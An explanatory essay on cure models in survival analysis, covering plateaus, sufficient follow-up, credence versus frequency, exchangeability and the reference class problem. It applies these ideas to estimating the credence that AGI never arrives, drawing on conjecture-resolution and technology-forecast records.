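# Cure fractions in populations and the credence that AGI never arrives

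## What is a cure fraction, and what is a credence that AGI never arrives?

A cure fraction is the share of a population that will never experience a given event. The term comes from cancer medicine, where some patients relapse after treatment and others never do. Statisticians estimate the fraction with cure models, which belong to survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long things take to happen. These models are now used well beyond medicine. Amico and Van Keilegom (2017), in *Cure models in survival analysis*, give the examples of unemployed people who never find another job and machines that never fail.

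A forecaster can use the same formula for a single event, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive work. Someone may spread most of their probability over the coming decades and keep 10% for the possibility that AGI never arrives. That 10% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. It takes the place of the cure fraction of a group of patients in the formula, but it is less clear that it behaves like one, because there are many patients and only one arrival of AGI.

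### Ten patients

Suppose surgeons remove a tumour from each of ten patients, and doctors follow them for eight years to see whether the cancer returns. Two relapse in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. In the fourth year, a patient who is still free of cancer moves abroad, and the doctors lose touch with her. One of the remaining four relapses in the fifth year. The other three are still well when the study ends.

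The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. "Survival" here means going without a relapse. Five of the ten patients are relapse-free after three years, so the estimate of S(3) is 0.5. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among those who have not had it yet. Two of the ten patients relapse in the first year and two of the remaining eight in the second, so the yearly hazard rises from 20% to 25% although the number of relapses is the same. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) point out in *Survival Analysis Part I* that the survival function and the hazard can each be calculated from the other.

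A patient is censored when observation ends before the event, so the doctors know only that it had not happened by then. Four of the ten patients here are censored: the one who went abroad and the three who were still well at the end. A different event can also cut observation short. Clark and colleagues show the records of ten women with ovarian cancer. Seven died, two of them from other causes. A researcher interested only in deaths from ovarian cancer has to treat those two as censored, since nobody can say when the cancer would have killed them, or whether it would have.

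The Kaplan–Meier curve, the usual estimate of the survival function, counts each patient only while she is under observation. In the fifth year, four patients are still being observed and one relapses, so the estimate of S(5) is 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375. The curve then stays flat until the end of the study. The last three patients may be cured, or one of them may relapse in year nine.

### The formula

Most survival models assume that everyone has the event eventually, which means that S(t) falls to zero. The mixture cure model drops that assumption and splits the population in two:

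S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t)

Here π is the cure fraction and 1 − π is the share of the population that is susceptible, meaning that the event will happen to them at some date. S_u(t) is the probability that a susceptible patient has not yet relapsed by time t. The formula adds the cured to the susceptible patients who have not yet relapsed, which gives the share of the population that is relapse-free at time t. S_u(t) starts at 1 and falls to 0, so S(t) starts at 1 and levels off at π.

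Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, distinguish the two parts of the model. Incidence is whether the event can occur, and latency is when it will occur if it can. In their example, cancer of the tonsil, the tumour cannot come back if radiation kills every cancer cell. If some cells survive, most recurrences appear within a fairly well-known window of time.

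Boag proposed the model in 1949 and fitted it to the records of 121 women with breast cancer. In 1952, Berkson and Gage published a version in which susceptible patients have a constant hazard. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cured share in Boag's data at 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.48.

No treatment makes anyone immune to death, so in studies of mortality the cure fraction is the share of patients whose hazard eventually becomes negligible, as Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*. Researchers also can't observe who is cured. A relapse proves that a patient was susceptible, but a patient who hasn't relapsed may be either cured or susceptible. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues therefore recommend reading the model as a description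 of proportions in a population rather than a way to sort individual patients. Lázaro, Armero and Gómez-Rubio (2018) make the same point in *Approximate Bayesian inference for mixture cure models*. Researchers who work on cure models are thus already wary of drawing conclusions about a single case from a group, as someone applying these models to AGI would have to do.

### The same curve for one forecaster

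Suppose 1,000 patients have a slow-growing cancer with a cure fraction of 10%, meaning that 100 of them will never relapse. Half of the 900 susceptible patients relapse within ten years, half of the remainder within the next ten, and so on. Suppose also that a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI never arrives. If it does arrive, she thinks there is an even chance that it comes within ten years and, if it hasn't by then, an even chance that it comes in the next ten.

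| Years from the start | S_u(t) | S(t) | Patients still free of relapse, out of 1,000 | Forecaster's credence that AGI has not arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 (100 cured, 900 susceptible) | 100% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 550 (100 cured, 450 susceptible) | 55% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 325 (100 cured, 225 susceptible) | 32.5% |
| 40 | 0.0625 | 0.156 | 156 (100 cured, 56 susceptible) | 15.6% |
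| No limit | 0 | 0.10 | 100 (all cured) | 10% |

The curves are identical, and so are the hazards. Each susceptible patient has a constant hazard of about 6.9% a year, but the hazard for the whole group falls from about 6.2% at the start to 2.5% by year 40. It falls because relapses remove susceptible patients, so the cured make up a growing share of those who are left. The forecaster's hazard for AGI falls along the same path because her credence in "never" grows with every year that passes without AGI.

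The two columns on the right still describe different things. The 100 cured patients are actual people. If two hospitals disagree about how many there are, at least one is wrong, and enough years of follow-up would show which. The forecaster's column has no such group, because there is no tenth of AGI that fails to arrive. If AGI counts as a population with a single unit, its cure fraction is 0 if AGI arrives and 1 if it never does. Her 10% therefore measures how confident she is that the fraction is 1, and is not an estimate of the fraction itself, as 0.30 is of Boag's.

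### Frequency, credence and chance

One formula can fit both cases because the rules of probability require little. No probability can be negative, the total must be 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can be added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that lengths and masses, suitably scaled, also obey these rules, though they aren't probabilities. So a shared formula is weak evidence of a shared meaning. What π means depends on what kind of probability it is, and philosophers have long disagreed about that.

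One tradition identifies probability with relative frequency. The mathematician Richard von Mises gave it a strict form in *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, first published in German in 1928. He allowed probabilities only in a "collective", an endless series of similar cases in which the share of each outcome approaches a limit. The series must also be random, meaning that the limit stays the same in any endless sub-series chosen without regard to the outcomes (Broad 1937). A coin that alternated strictly between heads and tails would fail this test, because taking every second toss would give only heads or only tails.

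Von Mises accepted that a single case has no probability. When an insurer speaks of the probability that a man of forty dies within the year, it means the death rate in a large group of such men. For von Mises, the phrase has no meaning when applied to one particular man, however much his doctors know about his health. The man belongs to many groups with different death rates, and none of these rates is his own. On this view, Boag's 0.30 can be a probability, but the forecaster's 10% for AGI cannot. Some later frequentists think their approach can handle single events, but they must specify the series or model to which the event belongs, which is hard to do for AGI.

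In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey in England and Bruno de Finetti in Italy instead treated a probability as a degree of belief, whose strength is shown by how a person bets. A forecaster with a credence of 10% in "never" regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI never arrives. Her fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI does arrive must then be ninety cents. If she would pay 95 cents for it, anyone could sell her both tickets for $1.05, and because only one of them will pay out, she would lose five cents whatever happened. De Finetti called credences coherent if they avoid sure losses of this kind. Coherence limits how her credences fit together, but a forecaster who gives "never" 40% and adjusts her other credences to match is just as coherent.

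No one can ever collect on a bet that AGI never arrives, because it could always arrive later. But a ticket that pays one dollar if AGI arrives by a given year, such as 2050 or 2100, does settle. If a forecaster's prices for these tickets approach ninety cents as the deadline moves later, her credence that AGI never arrives is the remaining 10%.

Coherence is a weak requirement, and a critic may call a credence of 10% a poor judgement even though no bookmaker could exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a notion of probability that fits this criticism, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. Two forecasters can then dispute whether the evidence favours 10% or 40% without assuming there is a population to count.

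Chance is a feature of the physical world. A radium atom has a certain chance of decaying within 10,000 years, whatever anyone believes about it. If AGI is impossible, the chance that it arrives has always been zero, even if a forecaster was 90% confident that it would. Similarly, if radiation killed every cancer cell in a patient's tonsil, her chance of a recurrence from that tumour is zero, even if her doctor is right, given what he knows, to be 70% confident of one.

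Two forecasters can have the same credence that AGI never arrives but disagree about the chance of that outcome, and the formula does not distinguish their views. One may give 10% credence to AGI being impossible and believe that it will certainly arrive if it is possible. In his view, the chance of "never" is already either 0 or 1, but he does not know which. The other may be certain that AGI is possible but see a 10% chance that some historical accident, such as a lasting collapse of industry, prevents it. In her view, the chance of "never" is 0.10. Both set π = 0.10 and may draw the same curve, but they would look for quite different evidence.

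### Exchangeable units

Frequencies and credences are connected when units are exchangeable, a condition that de Finetti identified. Units are exchangeable for a given person if reordering or relabelling them doesn't change that person's joint probabilities about them. A doctor who knows nothing that distinguishes Anna from Ben will give "Anna is cured and Ben is not" the same probability as "Ben is cured and Anna is not". If she learns that Anna's tumour was at an early stage and Ben's was advanced, she will no longer give the two outcomes the same probability. Statisticians then let π vary with the stage of the tumour, and treat patients as exchangeable only within a stage.

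Exchangeable cases need not be independent. If the doctor hears that most of the other patients were cured, she should become more hopeful about Anna. De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of yes-or-no cases as exchangeable must reason as if the series had some unknown frequency, with their credence spread over its possible values. If the doctor starts by regarding every cure fraction between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then learns that 30 out of 100 patients were cured, her credence that the next one is cured should be 31/102, or about 30%. This is still a degree of belief, but it now depends mostly on the patient count, so doctors who started from rather different opinions would end up close to the same figure.

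Exchangeability is trivial for AGI alone because there is no other unit to swap it with, so it gives no count. A forecaster who wants a count has to name other units, perhaps past technologies, and argue that they resemble AGI closely enough to belong in the same series.

Some of the operations statisticians perform on π, such as subtracting it from 1 or calculating S(t) from it, use only the rules of probability and also make sense for a credence. Others require a group of patients. If a hospital with 100 patients and a cure fraction of 20% pools its records with a hospital that has 300 patients and a cure fraction of 40%, the combined figure of 35% is the true share of cured people among the 400. Averaging two forecasters' credences in "never" also gives a number, but it isn't the share of any group. Statisticians also estimate π from a plateau, put a confidence interval around it and revise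 it as time passes. Which of these operations keep their meaning when π is one person's credence about one event?

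## What do many patients reveal that one unfinished wait cannot?

Doctors can estimate what share of their patients are cured without knowing which ones. They follow a large group until nearly all the susceptible patients have relapsed. The Kaplan–Meier curve falls as they relapse and then levels off, and the height of this plateau is the estimate of the cure fraction.

### Reading the plateau

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same operation. It cures 400 of them. The other 600 are still susceptible, and each year 30% of those who are still well relapse. Nobody drops out of the study. After 20 years, fewer than one of the 600, on average, is still free of relapse. The curve has been almost flat for years, and the doctors divide the 400 patients on the plateau by 1,000 to estimate a cure fraction of 0.40.

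If surgeons treated another 1,000 patients from the same population, the cured fraction would probably differ slightly from 0.4. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 0.015, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.43. With 100 patients, the standard error would be 0.049 and the interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.50.

A study of the same 1,000 patients that stopped after one year would have recorded 180 relapses. A cure fraction of 0.40 and a yearly relapse risk of 30% for everyone else would explain that count just as well as no cures and a yearly risk of 18% for every patient.

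| Years of follow-up | Relapse-free if 400 are cured and the rest have a 30% yearly risk | Relapse-free if nobody is cured and all have an 18% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 820 |
| 2 | 694 | 672 |
| 5 | 501 | 371 |
| 10 | 417 | 137 |
| 20 | 400 | 19 |

After two years the two explanations differ by 22 patients, a gap that chance could easily produce. By the fifth year they differ by 130, but even that gap depends on assuming a constant yearly risk. A doctor who lets the risk change over time can match the first column throughout the study without any cures, by supposing that the remaining patients will relapse after the study ends.

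### How long is long enough?

Statisticians call follow-up sufficient, in the strict sense, if the longest possible observation period is at least as long as the longest time a susceptible patient can take to relapse. The plateau then approaches the true cure fraction as the number of patients grows. If follow-up is shorter, the end of the curve settles above that fraction, and recruiting more patients for the same short period doesn't correct the error.

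The time needed varies widely between diseases. Maller and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis of American cancer registries by Tai and colleagues, who put the point of "statistical cure" at 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer and 25.2 years for salivary gland cancer. For breast and thyroid cancer, records going back to 1973 were still too short to establish that point.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analyse a trial of 261 leukaemia patients, 174 of whom died, relapsed or failed to go into remission. The last of these events came 4.6 years after the patient entered the trial, and the longest follow-up was 7.3 years. The survival curve levels off at 0.327, and a mixture cure model gives a cure fraction of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.38. When the researchers cut the same records off at one year, the curve was still falling. According to their model, about 28% of the susceptible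 patients had not yet had an event by then. Taking the curve's height at one year as the cure fraction would have given roughly 0.51.

Maller and colleagues describe a test that judges a plateau by counting events instead of by eye. The statistician measures the flat stretch, from the last event to the end of observation, and counts the events in a window of the same length leading up to the last event. If follow-up is too short, events continue until close to the end, so the flat stretch is brief and few events fall within a window of that length. In a large trial with insufficient follow-up, the count would reach ten or more only about 5% of the time. In the leukaemia trial, the flat stretch lasted 2.7 years and the window before it contained 19 events.

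The strict condition is hardly ever met, because many cancers occasionally return after 20 years. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) therefore proposes a looser one. Follow-up is "practically" sufficient if a susceptible patient's chance of having the event after the study ends is below a chosen threshold, such as 1%. With a 1% threshold, the plateau overstates the cure fraction by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the sampling error in most trials.

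Yuen and Musta's test is based on how often events are still occurring when the study ends. They assume that events do not become more frequent later, so if events are already rare by then, few can be left. The statistician must also use medical knowledge to choose a time by which practically every susceptible patient will have had the event. Yuen and Musta tried the test on simulated studies of 250 to 1,000 patients. In one set of simulations, susceptible patients could have the event arbitrarily late, so follow-up was never sufficient in the strict sense. The counting test still classified it as sufficient far more often than the intended 5% of the time. The better of Yuen and Musta's two new tests stayed closer to its own intended error rate, though it also did badly when most patients were cured and events were scarce.

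Both of these tests assume that follow-up is too short unless the data show otherwise. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time*, instead assume that it is long enough until the data show otherwise. They subtract the cure fraction in a fitted model from the height of the plateau, and take a clearly positive difference as evidence that the study ended too early. This relies on the model being right about the years after the study, which nobody has observed. Yuen and Musta consider it safer, when in doubt, to assume that follow-up is too short, since mistaking a short study for a long one leads to wrong conclusions about cure.

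The approach of Silva-Resende and colleagues does have the advantage of giving a number of years. If the latency distribution is a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with a shape parameter a and a scale parameter b, the share of susceptible patients still waiting falls to ε at time

t = b(−ln ε)^(1/a)

The model for the leukaemia trial has a = 0.80 and b = 0.75 years. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about five years, and the trial ran for more than seven.

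Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025) point out in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* that follow-up can be sufficient for a population as a whole but too short for some groups within it. Suppose nine in ten susceptible patients have a fast-growing tumour with a hazard of 2 a year, and the rest have a slow-growing one with a hazard of 1 a year. After three years, only 0.7% of all susceptible patients have yet to relapse, which meets the 1% standard, but the share is 5% among those with slow-growing tumours. A researcher who wants to know how the cure fraction depends on the type of tumour needs sufficient follow-up for each type. The researcher could test each group separately and require all of them to pass, but Yuen and colleagues note that this makes sufficient follow-up hard to detect when there are many groups. They propose testing only the group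 in which follow-up is least likely to be sufficient.

Even with many patients, whether the data suggest a cure fraction can depend on how the hospital kept its records. In one study of 48 transplant patients, followed for at most 1.6 years, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found little visual evidence of a cure fraction. When they discarded the data from after the first year, both the curve and the tests favoured a cure model. They suspect that reporting changed after the first year, when the trial stopped actively following its patients.

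### One unit, still waiting

Now replace the patients with a single unit that has gone t years without the event, as the world has with AGI. Assume that the forecaster somehow knows the latency distribution, so that π is the only unknown. The likelihood of a value of π is the probability that the unit would still be waiting if that value were correct:

L(π) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t) = S_u(t) + π(1 − S_u(t))

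In a trial, statisticians use this expression for every censored patient. For a patient who relapses at time t, they use (1 − π) f_u(t), where f_u is the density of the latency distribution. They then estimate π by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the product of all the patients' terms largest. The terms for censored patients increase with π and those for relapses decrease, so the estimate usually falls between 0 and 1.

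With one unit still waiting, there are no relapses to provide evidence for a low π. Once S_u(t) is below 1, the likelihood increases linearly with π and is largest at π = 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore 1, whether we have waited one day or 40 years without AGI. If AGI then arrived, the estimate would drop to 0.

The estimate does not show how little evidence there is. For the forecaster in the earlier example, S_u halves every ten years. After one year without AGI, the likelihood is 0.93 at π = 0 and 1 at π = 1, so the wait is only 1.07 times as probable if AGI never arrives as if it certainly does. If 1,000 patients with the same latency distribution had all gone a year without relapsing, the corresponding ratio would be that ratio raised to the 1,000th power, or about 10^30. After 40 years without AGI, the ratio for the single wait would be 16.

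Even these modest ratios depend on knowing the latency distribution. If we don't know it, a model with π = 1 and a model with π = 0 in which the event always comes after t both give the wait a probability of 1.

The standard error fails in a different way, because the formula used for the 1,000 patients gives √(1 × 0 / 1) = 0, which would mean that one uneventful day left no uncertainty. A statistician could instead treat π as an unknown chance and build a 95% confidence interval by rejecting every value that makes a wait this long less than 5% probable. For the forecaster's latency distribution, this interval would run from 0 to 1 for the first 43 years. The lower end would then rise, but it could never pass 0.05, because with π = 0.05 even an endless wait has a 5% chance.

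The Kaplan–Meier curve for one waiting unit is a horizontal line at 1. A plateau in a trial is informative because it comes after many relapses, which show how long susceptible patients usually take to relapse. The single unit's curve is also flat, but no events come before it to provide that information. A test of fit, which compares the shape of a model's curve with that of the data, doesn't help either, because with π = 1 every latency distribution produces the same horizontal line.

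The tests for sufficient follow-up also fail with one unfinished wait. Maller and colleagues set aside samples in which every observation is censored, calling the case "anomalous or ambiguous", because there is no last event to count back from. Under the approach of Silva-Resende and colleagues, the height of the survival curve and the estimated cure fraction would both be 1. A difference of zero between them would suggest sufficient follow-up in a large trial, but a single unfinished wait would produce the same result on its first day.

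Regression on covariates, meaning measured characteristics such as age or tumour type, requires units that differ from one another. Doctors can learn that early tumours are more often curable because they have treated both early and advanced ones. Splitting 40 years without AGI into 40 yearly records, each with its own level of research spending, would not let a forecaster learn how spending affects AGI's arrival. AGI arrived in none of those years, so the best-fitting yearly hazard is zero whatever the spending was. The records also share a single answer to whether AGI will ever arrive, whereas each of 40 patients may or may not be cured.

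### Why only the mean of π matters

A forecaster can avoid maximum likelihood by starting with a prior, a probability distribution for π that expresses her opinion before she sees the data. Suppose she treats π as the chance that AGI never arrives, gives equal credence to the values 0.05 and 0.15, and takes S_u to be 0.25 for a wait of 20 years. The probability that AGI has still not arrived by then is 0.2875 if π is 0.05 and 0.3625 if it is 0.15. The average is 0.325, the same probability she would get by setting π to 0.10.

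The same holds for any prior. Let m be the mean of her distribution for π. Her probability that the event has not happened by time t is the average of the formula over that distribution:

E[π + (1 − π) S_u(t)] = m + (1 − m) S_u(t)

The letter E stands for this average. π appears in the formula only to the first power, so averaging replaces it with m. This works for every date t, and the probabilities for all the dates make up her entire forecast for the unit. Two forecasters with the same mean and latency distribution will therefore agree on every bet about when AGI arrives, even if one has a precise opinion about π and the other a vague one. They will keep agreeing as the wait goes on, since each calculates her later credences from the same forecast.

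Suppose the forecaster's prior for the fraction of units that never have the event is Beta(a, b). Its mean is a/(a + b), and it acts as if the forecaster had already seen a units that never have the event and b units that do. Beta(1, 9) therefore represents ten earlier units and Beta(10, 90) represents a hundred. Both have a mean of 10%, so they give identical forecasts for one unit, even though their standard deviations are 9 and 3 percentage points respectively.

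The Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) priors give different credences only when the forecaster considers a second unit that she regards as exchangeable with the first. If she learns that the first will never have the event, she adds one case to her tally, and her credence that the second never will becomes 2/11, or 18%, under Beta(1, 9) and 11/101, or 11%, under Beta(10, 90). Nobody can observe "never" directly. More realistically, she learns only that the first unit has waited 20 years without the event, and the difference between the two credences is then much smaller.

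| Opinion about π | Credence that one unit never has the event | Credence that a second never does, if the first never does | Credence that a second never does, if the first has waited 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| 10% credence in π = 1, 90% in π = 0 | 10% | 100% | 30.8% |

The top and bottom rows correspond to the two forecasters described earlier, one who saw a chance of an accident and one who was unsure whether AGI is possible. Their views are very different, but they agree on the probability of every possible record of AGI's arrival or non-arrival, so no such record could favour one over the other.

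The result assumes that her beliefs about the latency distribution are independent of her beliefs about π. Someone may reasonably think that if AGI is hard to build, it is both more likely never to arrive and likely to take longer if it does. Suppose she gives equal credence to two cases. In the first, π is 0 and the probability that AGI is still to come halves every five years. In the second, π is 0.20 and that probability halves every 20 years. Her probability of no AGI after 20 years is 33.1%. If she treated the two uncertainties as independent, with the same averages, she would get 35.3%. The mean of π is therefore no longer enough to determine her forecast, although it still determines her credence in "never".

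If a forecaster reports "10%, give or take five points", the range may still be useful. It could show how far she expects her estimate to move after hearing a new argument, or how much she would learn about AGI from the fate of a similar technology. It doesn't change her present odds for AGI, and it isn't a confidence interval, because she has no sample of AGIs from which to calculate one.

Without a population, she can still use the rules of probability to keep her beliefs coherent. Her probability that AGI has not arrived by a given date can't rise as the date moves later. If she is unsure about π, she can average over its possible values. When a year passes without AGI, she can update her credence by conditional probability. These rules don't give her a starting credence, and to get one by counting, she would need other units.

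## Can other technologies or other laboratories supply the missing population?

A forecaster who needs a population could count each of the several laboratories trying to build AGI as one unit, as doctors count each patient. Or she could treat AGI as one ambitious technology among many and ask what share of those technologies nobody ever built.

### Ten laboratories

Suppose ten laboratories are working on AGI, and the forecaster gives each a 10% chance of being unable to succeed, however long it tries. If their prospects were independent, the chance that none could ever succeed would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. She would have to be practically certain that AGI will arrive, just because ten laboratories are trying.

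This reasoning fails if her 10% is the probability that AGI is impossible. In that case, either all ten laboratories can succeed or none can. The chance that none can is therefore 10%, and it would still be 10% with a thousand laboratories.

| Belief about the ten laboratories | Chance that a given laboratory can never succeed | Chance that none of them can |
|---|---|---|
| Independent statuses | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
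| Exchangeable, with a Beta(1, 9) prior | 10% | 1 in 92,378 |
| One shared status | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The figure in the middle row is the product of ten fractions, 1/10 × 2/11 × 3/12 and so on, because under this prior, learning that one laboratory can never succeed raises her credence that the next one can't either. The laboratories are exchangeable in all three rows, so exchangeability alone doesn't make them ten separate pieces of information about whether AGI is possible.

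A laboratory can also fail for reasons of its own, such as a bad research plan or a lack of money. Suppose a forecaster has a 10% credence that AGI is impossible and thinks that, if it is possible, each laboratory has an independent 30% chance of never building it. With one laboratory, her credence that AGI never arrives is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%. It falls to 18% with two laboratories and 10.2% with five, but no number of laboratories can bring it below 10%. The laboratories' failures are probably not fully independent, because laboratories read the same papers and buy the same chips.

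If AGI is possible, ten laboratories will probably build it sooner than one would, so the number of laboratories belongs in the latency distribution. But having more laboratories can't produce a plateau, because the first success would show that AGI was possible for all of them.

### The reference class problem

To learn about impossibility, the forecaster needs units that might differ in whether they are possible. Other technologies differ in this way. Inventors have designed perpetual motion machines for centuries, and all of them failed because such a machine would break the laws of thermodynamics. Inventors also failed for centuries to build a powered aeroplane, until the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. Physicists have been trying since the 1950s to build nuclear fusion power stations, but none yet supplies electricity to the public.

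The share of technologies never achieved is 1 if AGI is grouped with perpetual motion machines, but looks close to 0 if it is grouped with powered flight, as a machine that does something animals already do. Fusion power can't be counted either way yet because, like AGI, it is censored, meaning that it hasn't been achieved so far but still might be.

A forecaster in 1890 who looked only at the record of failed attempts could not have known that aeroplanes were possible and perpetual motion machines were not. She would have needed to know some physics, or to have noticed that birds show heavy objects can fly. Anyone who knows enough to place AGI firmly among the possible or the impossible technologies has already settled most of the question of whether it will ever arrive, and counting the other technologies in that class adds little.

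The same difficulty arises with von Mises's man of forty, who belongs to many groups with different death rates. The logician John Venn described it in 1866, and philosophers call it the reference class problem: which group's frequency should be used? Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century frequentist, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A doctor can follow that advice by moving from all cancer patients to patients of the same age with the same type of tumour, and stopping before the numbers become too small. The advice doesn't settle the choice when two equally narrow classes have different frequencies. For AGI, it fails almost immediately, because each detail that makes the class a better match removes members, and the best match contains only AGI.

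Treating π as a credence rather than a frequency does not necessarily avoid the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most other interpretations of probability face a version of it. A theory on which probability measures evidential support, for example, has to specify which evidence counts. A subjectivist who asks only for coherence avoids the problem, but Hájek thinks her theory then fails to explain why her credences should be a good guide to action. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. There would then be one probability that AGI never arrives given that it is an ambitious technology, another given that it is a computer program, and so on. This removes the puzzle about which of them is the true probability, but the forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

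Doctors have had a similar argument about individual patients. Jonathan Fuller proposed that they read probabilities as credences about the individual case. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that doctors would still face the hard part, deciding which objective considerations should shape the credence.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish finding one individual's probability from predicting for many individuals at once. They argue that purely statistical methods can efficiently reduce the second problem but can't solve the first. A forecast of whether AGI will ever arrive is a single prediction, so these methods don't solve the forecaster's problem.

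### How long do conjectures stay open?

Mathematics is an attractive source of comparisons because conjectures have starting dates and most of their solutions are unambiguous. In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle "P versus NP", a famous question about the limits of computation, by 2024. A reader of *New Scientist*, where the estimate appeared, pointed out that they had looked only at solved problems. Leaving out unsolved problems, which survival analysis calls censored units, guarantees an estimated never share of zero.

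*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) includes open problems as well as solved ones. It covers the 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list that could be dated, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were still open. A constant solution rate of 1% a year, meaning an average wait of 100 years, fitted reasonably well. Three other families of curves fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette judged the data too few and too unstable for firm conclusions. The number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, so many problems on the list had not had long to be solved.

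They nevertheless gave a best guess of 41% that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, which it was not. They say this figure allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant rate of 1% a year gives the same 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so at that constant rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only about 11%.

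AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made a similar attempt. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020 and drew a Kaplan–Meier curve. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted it closely. The half-life in Hisano and Sornette's model is 69 years, although both groups started from Wikipedia.

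An exponential curve falls to zero, so both groups had assumed that mathematicians eventually settle every conjecture. A cure model with a large never share can look almost the same:

| Years since the conjecture | Still open if the half-life is 117 years and all are eventually settled | Still open if 20% are never settled and the half-life of the rest is 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | 73% |
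| 100 | 55% | 55% |
| 200 | 31% | 36% |

The two columns diverge only after a century or more, where Bergal says the data are thin. The Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero at 750 years only because mathematicians had settled the conjecture with the longest recorded wait. If the list had contained one older problem that was still open, the curve would have ended above zero.

Whether it contains such a problem depends partly on what people remember. Bergal suspects that an old conjecture is more likely to be remembered if someone solved it. The forgotten ones may include many that nobody ever settled, which would make the share that are never settled look too small. She also notes that especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make the waiting times look too long. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out.

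A compiled list relies less on memory. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom and Terence Tao maintain a database of them. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 1,221 problems in the version of 17 October 2026. Mathematicians or AI systems had resolved 576 of them, leaving 645 unresolved. Three of the unresolved problems are known to be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so nobody can prove or disprove them from those axioms. If only an answer from the standard axioms counts as a resolution, these three are rare cases in which "never" is established, and the never share of the list is between 0.2% (those three) and 53% (all the unresolved problems).

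The list also changes as people study it. Willems reports that the resolved share has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the database's first snapshot. Contributors added about 230 problems over the same period, so the number of unresolved problems barely changed. A forecaster who used the unresolved share as her credence in "never" would have lowered it by 12 percentage points, partly because of new solutions and partly because of which problems contributors chose to add.

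Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 open conjectures that Bloom selected in August 2026 to test AI systems, choosing those that seemed hardest and most interesting. By 29 October, mathematicians or AI systems had settled 17 of them. In August, nothing in the record of failed attempts had distinguished those 17 from the other 51.

Those solutions were also not independent. Bloom had chosen problems so that solving one would not immediately settle another, but a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October solved many of them at once. An advance in method can raise the hazard for a whole class of problems together, so the 68 conjectures provide fewer than 68 independent tests of how long hard problems stay unsolved.

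### What became of predicted technologies?

Past technology forecasts are a closer comparison for AGI, and some of the lists were fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct. A forecaster would start from a failure rate above 50% if they compared AGI with the whole list, but about 20% if they compared it only with the computing and communication forecasts.

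Neither rate gives the share of innovations that will never appear, because an innovation that missed the deadline could still appear later. Some innovations also failed to appear for reasons other than feasibility. The economist John Kay points out that automated grocery stores, which were on the list, were technically feasible but people didn't want them.

Japan has a much larger record. Since 1971, its government has surveyed experts roughly every five years on which technologies to expect over the next 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which respondents see a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own. The first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, contained 4,320 topics. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that 12 expert panels later judged about 70% of these topics to have come true,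 fully or in part.

Yokoo notes that the fully realised share grows with time but the remaining 30% does not shrink. This looks like a plateau, and she suggests that the topics in that 30% are either out of reach for decades or obsolete. But the panels recorded only whether a topic had come true by the assessment, because the exact date was often hard to establish. Without dates, nobody can apply the tests for sufficient follow-up. Less than 20 years had also passed since the fifth survey, whose forecasts covered 30 years.

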